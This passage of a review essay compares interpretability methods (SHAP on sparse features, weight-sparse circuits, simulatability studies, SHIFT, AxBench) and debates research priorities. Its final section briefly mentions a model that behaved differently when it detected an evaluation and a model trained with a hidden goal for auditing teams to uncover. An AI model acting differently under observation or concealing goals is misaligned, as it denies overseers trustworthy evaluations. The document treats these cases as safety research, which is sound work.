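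Despite these results, SHAP may have described the probes correctly. Its values for the linear probe are exact, so the mismatch must come partly from the difference between the probe and GPT-2. A learned feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful".

The missing directions also have a simpler explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, the average score of learned feature j is

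w_j × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the reference sentences),

where w_j is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely a matter of chance. Averaging therefore discards the sign of the weight, which did track the direction of the effects. Scores for individual sentences did better. Among the learned features active in a sentence, their correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores, but 0.14 is still weak.

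Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP's AUROC for identifying the learned features whose activations had changed was 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, even though GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many learned features, each by too little to detect. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, but it gives a good reason to follow attribution on learned features with an intervention.

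### When a probe's direction becomes causal evidence

A probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require more than this to say that activations represent a property. They use three conditions adapted from Jacqueline Harding. For the concept "striped", a probe should be able to read the property from the activations. Removing that information should make the classifier worse at its task. Inserting it while the classifier processes an image of a plain horse should make the classifier respond as if the horse had stripes.

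The last condition, that the network can misrepresent its input, is stricter than it may seem. B's correction unit is active only when neither input is on, so a probe can detect this from the unit's activation. Removing that activation at (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to −1, so B uses the information. But inserting it into a run on (1, 0) makes B output 1, as it does when both inputs are on. B responds as it does at (0, 0) only if the shortfall unit changes as well.

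Steering means adding a concept's direction to a network's activations to change its output. If the concept's name describes the direction's role, steering should produce the change that the name predicts. A large but different change shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the name describes its role. Even a successful test leaves much unexplained. Barez and colleagues point out that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism behind it.

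### Constraining meaning or constraining structure

Researchers can also make a network easier to analyse by changing how they train it. Barez and colleagues contrast concept bottlenecks, which constrain what certain internal variables mean, with methods that constrain the network's structure. A bottleneck works best when people know which concepts they need. Steerling-8B's bottleneck has named concepts near the output, but training doesn't simplify the 32 transformer layers that compute them. Sparse-weight training instead forces most connections to zero throughout the network, but researchers must still work out what the remaining units mean.

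Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they used a search procedure to look for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every node outside it was held at its average activation. A node here is a hidden unit, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

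The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where that type determines the closing mark. The units and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

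Another circuit determines whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and they were right. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used their description of the circuit to predict a failure they could check.

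*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weight-sparse transformers one weight at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were individually interpretable, far more than in dense models.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes it less capable. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the leading models. They also interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

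Sparse training may also change the mechanism a network learns. Network A has four nonzero weights and biases, and B has nine. A limit of four would allow A but rule out B, so a researcher who trained a sparse network to study AND would probably find A's mechanism, even if the dense network in use worked like B.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse circuits to existing models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. A researcher can then edit a unit in the sparse model and test the corresponding change in the dense one. The results are preliminary.

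### What counts as "mechanistic"?

Researchers disagree about how to classify these mixed cases. Suppose someone trains a probe to find a direction for "legal text" in a language model, adds that direction to the activations, and finds that the model writes more like a lawyer. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", and this experiment qualifies under some but not others.

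| Use of the term | What it covers | Does the steering experiment count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations | Yes, for the part of the process it tests |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes, and so does the probe alone |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | It depends on who did it |
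| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes, and so does a heat map |

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an even narrower technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. The steering experiment doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't explain how the model recognises legal text or how the direction changes the choice of words. Much early circuit research doesn't meet it either. To meet the definition, an account of induction heads would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeated pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

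Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition of mechanistic interpretability that sets four conditions for an explanation. It must concern the neural network itself, not the software around it, and must refer to things that exist in the network. It must also trace the causes step by step without gaps and make predictions that could turn out to be false.

The steering experiment concerns the network and yields a testable prediction. It is less certain that the direction it uses is a real component of the model, because a different set of examples could produce a different direction. The experiment clearly doesn't meet the requirement for a chain without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude concept-based interpretability in general from mechanistic interpretability because it doesn't give a causal, step-by-step account, though they don't regard it as less valuable.

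Taken literally, this condition would also exclude the GPT-2 small circuit, which leaves the MLPs unexplained, so it works better as a goal than as a test of which papers belong to the field. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the four conditions as requirements for a valid explanation and compare valid explanations by other qualities, such as simplicity and success on new data.

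Their definition distinguishes matching a model's outputs from matching its internal steps, a difference the steering test misses. For example, Network A's formula matches Network B's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, but not B's internal activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to recover. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the related assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They compare networks to living things, which biologists can study as organs, cells or molecules, and argue that the best level of study depends on the purpose. On their account, a mechanistic explanation describes how organised parts interact to produce a behaviour. The steering experiment identifies a possible part and a way to intervene on it, but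 reveals little about how the parts are organised, so it provides at most a fragment of such an explanation.

Karimi (2026) goes further in *Position* and removes the distinction between these methods and circuit analysis. He argues that all the main questions in explainable AI are causal, and describes mechanistic interpretability as exact causal discovery on a network's computation graph. On this view, steering and changing a pixel both answer questions about what happens under an intervention. This is a useful way to compare methods, but it still matters whether a researcher changes an input or a hidden unit, as A and B show.

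The term "mechanistic interpretability" is also used culturally, to refer to the work of a particular research community. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the researchers behind the Circuits programme turned from images to language in 2021, when another community had already been studying the internals of language models for years. The two groups developed separately, and the newer one has often reinvented the older one's methods and rediscovered its findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to one group or the other partly by their authors' backgrounds. Williams and colleagues deliberately use the term more broadly, to include earlier and parallel work on language and vision.

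The label "mechanistic" can therefore mislead in both directions. Amnesic probing, which intervenes on BERT's activations, meets the narrow technical definition, although it came from the older language research community. A study that only lists the texts that most activate a learned feature may be called "mechanistic" without testing any cause.

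## Which methods have helped people solve practical problems?

A hospital choosing an X-ray classifier needs to know whether an explanation helps staff predict the classifier's mistakes or notice that it relies on a shortcut, and whether a simpler method would work as well. The hospital has little reason to care whether the explanation counts as mechanistic. Researchers have compared explanation methods with simple baselines on tasks like predicting mistakes and noticing shortcuts, and the baselines have often performed better.

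### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. Forward simulation has a weakness, because if a heat map encoded the answer, people could predict every output correctly without learning how the model works.

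Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by hiding the explanations during the test. They recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied 15 images in three sessions of five, along with the classifier's predictions and usually a heat map. After each session, the participant predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heat maps. One group never saw heat maps. Another saw maps computed from the image alone, to check whether any heat map would help by making people pay more attention.

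The first classifier distinguished wolves from huskies using the background. The second distinguished two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Both animal classifiers were wrong on half of the images, so someone who named each animal correctly would predict only half of their outputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions.

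| Heat map | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with wolves and huskies, and gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heat map shows only where the important features are. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which property of the ears the classifier uses. They also found that a method's score on a deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness, did not predict how much the method helped people.

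Concept explanations should show what a model relies on, but there is little evidence that they help people in practice. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which people identified what a model relied on no better with concept explanations than without any explanation.

Human studies are expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) replaced the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test using concepts, word scores from LIME and written rationales as explanations. Qwen 3.5 9B had to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Concepts and word scores significantly improved its predictions, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern reversed.

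In the baseline, the simulating models saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, yet they predicted over 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets. The classifier got half of the test examples wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. To reach 70%, it had to predict at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves and made little use of the explanations. In one test, a concept method described "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both led to the same average score of 0.712.

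*ConSim* replaced class names with labels such as "Class_1" to hide their meaning from the simulator. Poché and colleagues then added a fake method whose only "concept" was the name of the predicted class. It beat every real concept method because it revealed what the labels stood for. An explanation can therefore score well on the anonymised test by revealing the labels' meaning, without describing the classifier.

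These experiments did not include circuit descriptions, so they can't show whether reading a circuit would help people more than a heat map does.

### Noticing an unknown shortcut

The wolf and husky result suggests that heat maps can expose a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case in which nobody has warned the user about the shortcut. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They kept classifiers that switched to that class more than 85% of the time when the cue appeared on an image of another class.

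For hand X-rays with a tag, gradient maps for a classifier that used the tag had an average similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Maps for a classifier that ignored the tag scored 0.56. For dogs, maps for the classifier that ignored the tag scored higher than maps for the one that used it, 0.76 against 0.71. A tag that stands out in a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. Attribution methods also did poorly at revealing the blurred background.

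TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them directly. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's results did not differ significantly between classifiers with and without a shortcut.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some participants had been warned about the possible cues. Without explanations, the median rating for classifiers that used a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images, it was 3 among people who had not been warned. The explanations may have made them less confident, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV.

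*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The wolf and husky study also gives some support for this, although its participants had the advantage of seeing many of the classifier's mistakes, so they could compare the backgrounds of the images it got wrong.

### Removing a shortcut with SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the learned features that a classifier uses and removes the irrelevant ones. The researchers tested it on a linear classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The training data were short biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did, and nothing in the labels showed which one the classifier should use.

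1. They searched for a circuit of learned features that explained the classifier's accuracy, and found 67.
2. They read the texts that most activated each learned feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. They set those 55 to zero.
4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, accuracy on gender should be close to 50%, because a classifier that ignores gender can only guess it. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

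| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Removing 55 ordinary units | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is the fairest baseline for SHIFT because neither method needs balanced labels. The bottleneck classifies a text only by how closely the model's representation matches a list of concepts. SHIFT was 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting profession, and 8 points more accurate on the worst-performing group. The researchers also tested removing ordinary units, which they first tried to choose by reading what activated them. Hardly any were interpretable, so they used the balanced data to choose, but the results were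 still much worse than SHIFT's.

This is good evidence that learned features can be useful. But SHIFT is worth the effort only when balanced labels are unavailable, because ordinary training on balanced data did as well or better. The researchers who judged the learned features had also designed the dataset, so they knew that gender was the shortcut. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, this kind of knowledge made a large difference. SHIFT has an advantage over TCAV here, since people only have to recognise a suspicious feature on a list, not think of it beforehand. But the experiment didn't test whether someone with no warning about the shortcut would recognise it.

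SHIFT's circuit search narrows thousands of learned features to a list short enough to read, but its editing step ignores the circuit's connections between those features.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders, with the score

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with correct training − original accuracy).

This formula gives 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining and 0.69 for the bottleneck when applied to accuracy on profession in the table. The automatic test measures whether an autoencoder separates the shortcut from the intended concept, but no longer measures whether a person would recognise the shortcut.

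### Detecting and steering concepts in language models

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for making a model write about it. They used two Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from the names Neuronpedia lists for sparse autoencoder entries. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept and about 72 test examples, including some that used a related word in a different sense.

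To measure steering, another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't score well by filling the text with the concept and ignoring the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
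|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
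| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

Prompting was easily the best way to steer the model. A linear probe and the difference between averages were best at detecting concepts, and both take far less compute to train than an autoencoder. The probe was almost useless for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for making the model produce it.

Bad names caused most of the autoencoders' trouble with detection, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic names were often shallow. Using labelled examples instead of names to choose the entry closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. Detection was still hardly better than counting words, though, and steering did not improve.

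Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted these results. They matched autoencoder entries with the tags that people give to posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each entry. On several forums, steering with these entries came close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but still did worse than prompting. Keeping only the best matches made the task easier, so the experiment shows that some entries steer well, but not that a dictionary contains a good entry for every concept a user might want. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

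*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful benefit from using autoencoders for detection when labelled data is poor. It tested them on 113 classification tasks with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. With few examples or unbalanced classes, using validation data to choose the best of several kinds of probe worked about as well without autoencoder probes as with them. With wrong labels or changed test data, ordinary logistic regression did better than an autoencoder probe.

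An entry for "living room" responded to the English words rather than the idea of a living room. It identified the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French.

Another result shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Autoencoder probes that used only a text's last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the probes use the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use the whole text too.

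The autoencoders did help the researchers notice problems in their data. One entry responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models then voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences and judged 25% of the labels wrong. Logistic regression also identified many of the same mistakes, although the autoencoder entry was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. The researchers found the problem by reading the sentences the entry responded to, and benchmarks that score only accuracy don't measure that benefit.

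### The argument over priorities

Results like these have contributed to a dispute about how much effort circuit analysis deserves. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that an explanation of a large model can't be both short and complete. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far simpler model should have been enough. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

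Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", and they cite two examples from DeepMind. Researchers there spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components explained less of the behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and edits patterns of activity across many units without tracing how the model computes them.

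Their argument is convincing against the hope of describing a whole model, but weaker against explaining one behaviour. SHIFT made a useful repair with a list of 67 learned features, although in a tiny model. Their list of failures also includes saliency maps, which are not circuit analysis. Representation engineering, the alternative they prefer, has not clearly done better. In *AxBench*, one of its techniques, linear artificial tomography, scored 0.127 for steering, slightly below the autoencoders' 0.165.

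Defenders of detailed analysis ask instead how a model produces a behaviour, and they argue that only causal evidence from inside the model can answer that. Networks A and B, whose outputs differ only on unfamiliar inputs, are a small example. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that post-hoc explanations can be plausible without being accurate, and that developers can manipulate SHAP to credit harmless inputs while a model relies on sensitive ones.

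Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" camp that applies this reasoning to safety. Its members hope to understand a model well enough to rule out hidden failures, including deception, which a partial explanation can't do. They propose starting with lenient tests of learned features and circuits and tightening them as methods improve. They also admit that current tools fall far short and that detailed analysis of the largest models is sometimes intractable. *Interpretability as Alignment* notes that even at locating circuits, attribution methods often beat sparse autoencoder features on a recent benchmark.

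A "pragmatic" camp argues that researchers should choose tasks that resemble future safety problems and use whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation. Researchers suppressed this awareness with a steering vector to test how the model behaved without it. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognised an evaluation. In another exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it. The teams used different techniques, which researchers could then compare.

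The evidence on detection and steering favours the pragmatic camp, since probes and prompts do well and need few resources. But both benchmarks begin with a concept that someone has already named and labelled, which is where simple methods are strongest. The defenders' case depends on problems that nobody has anticipated. A more direct test would be to repeat the SHIFT experiment with judges who don't know that gender is the shortcut, and to give a second team the same amount of time with only the classifier's outputs.
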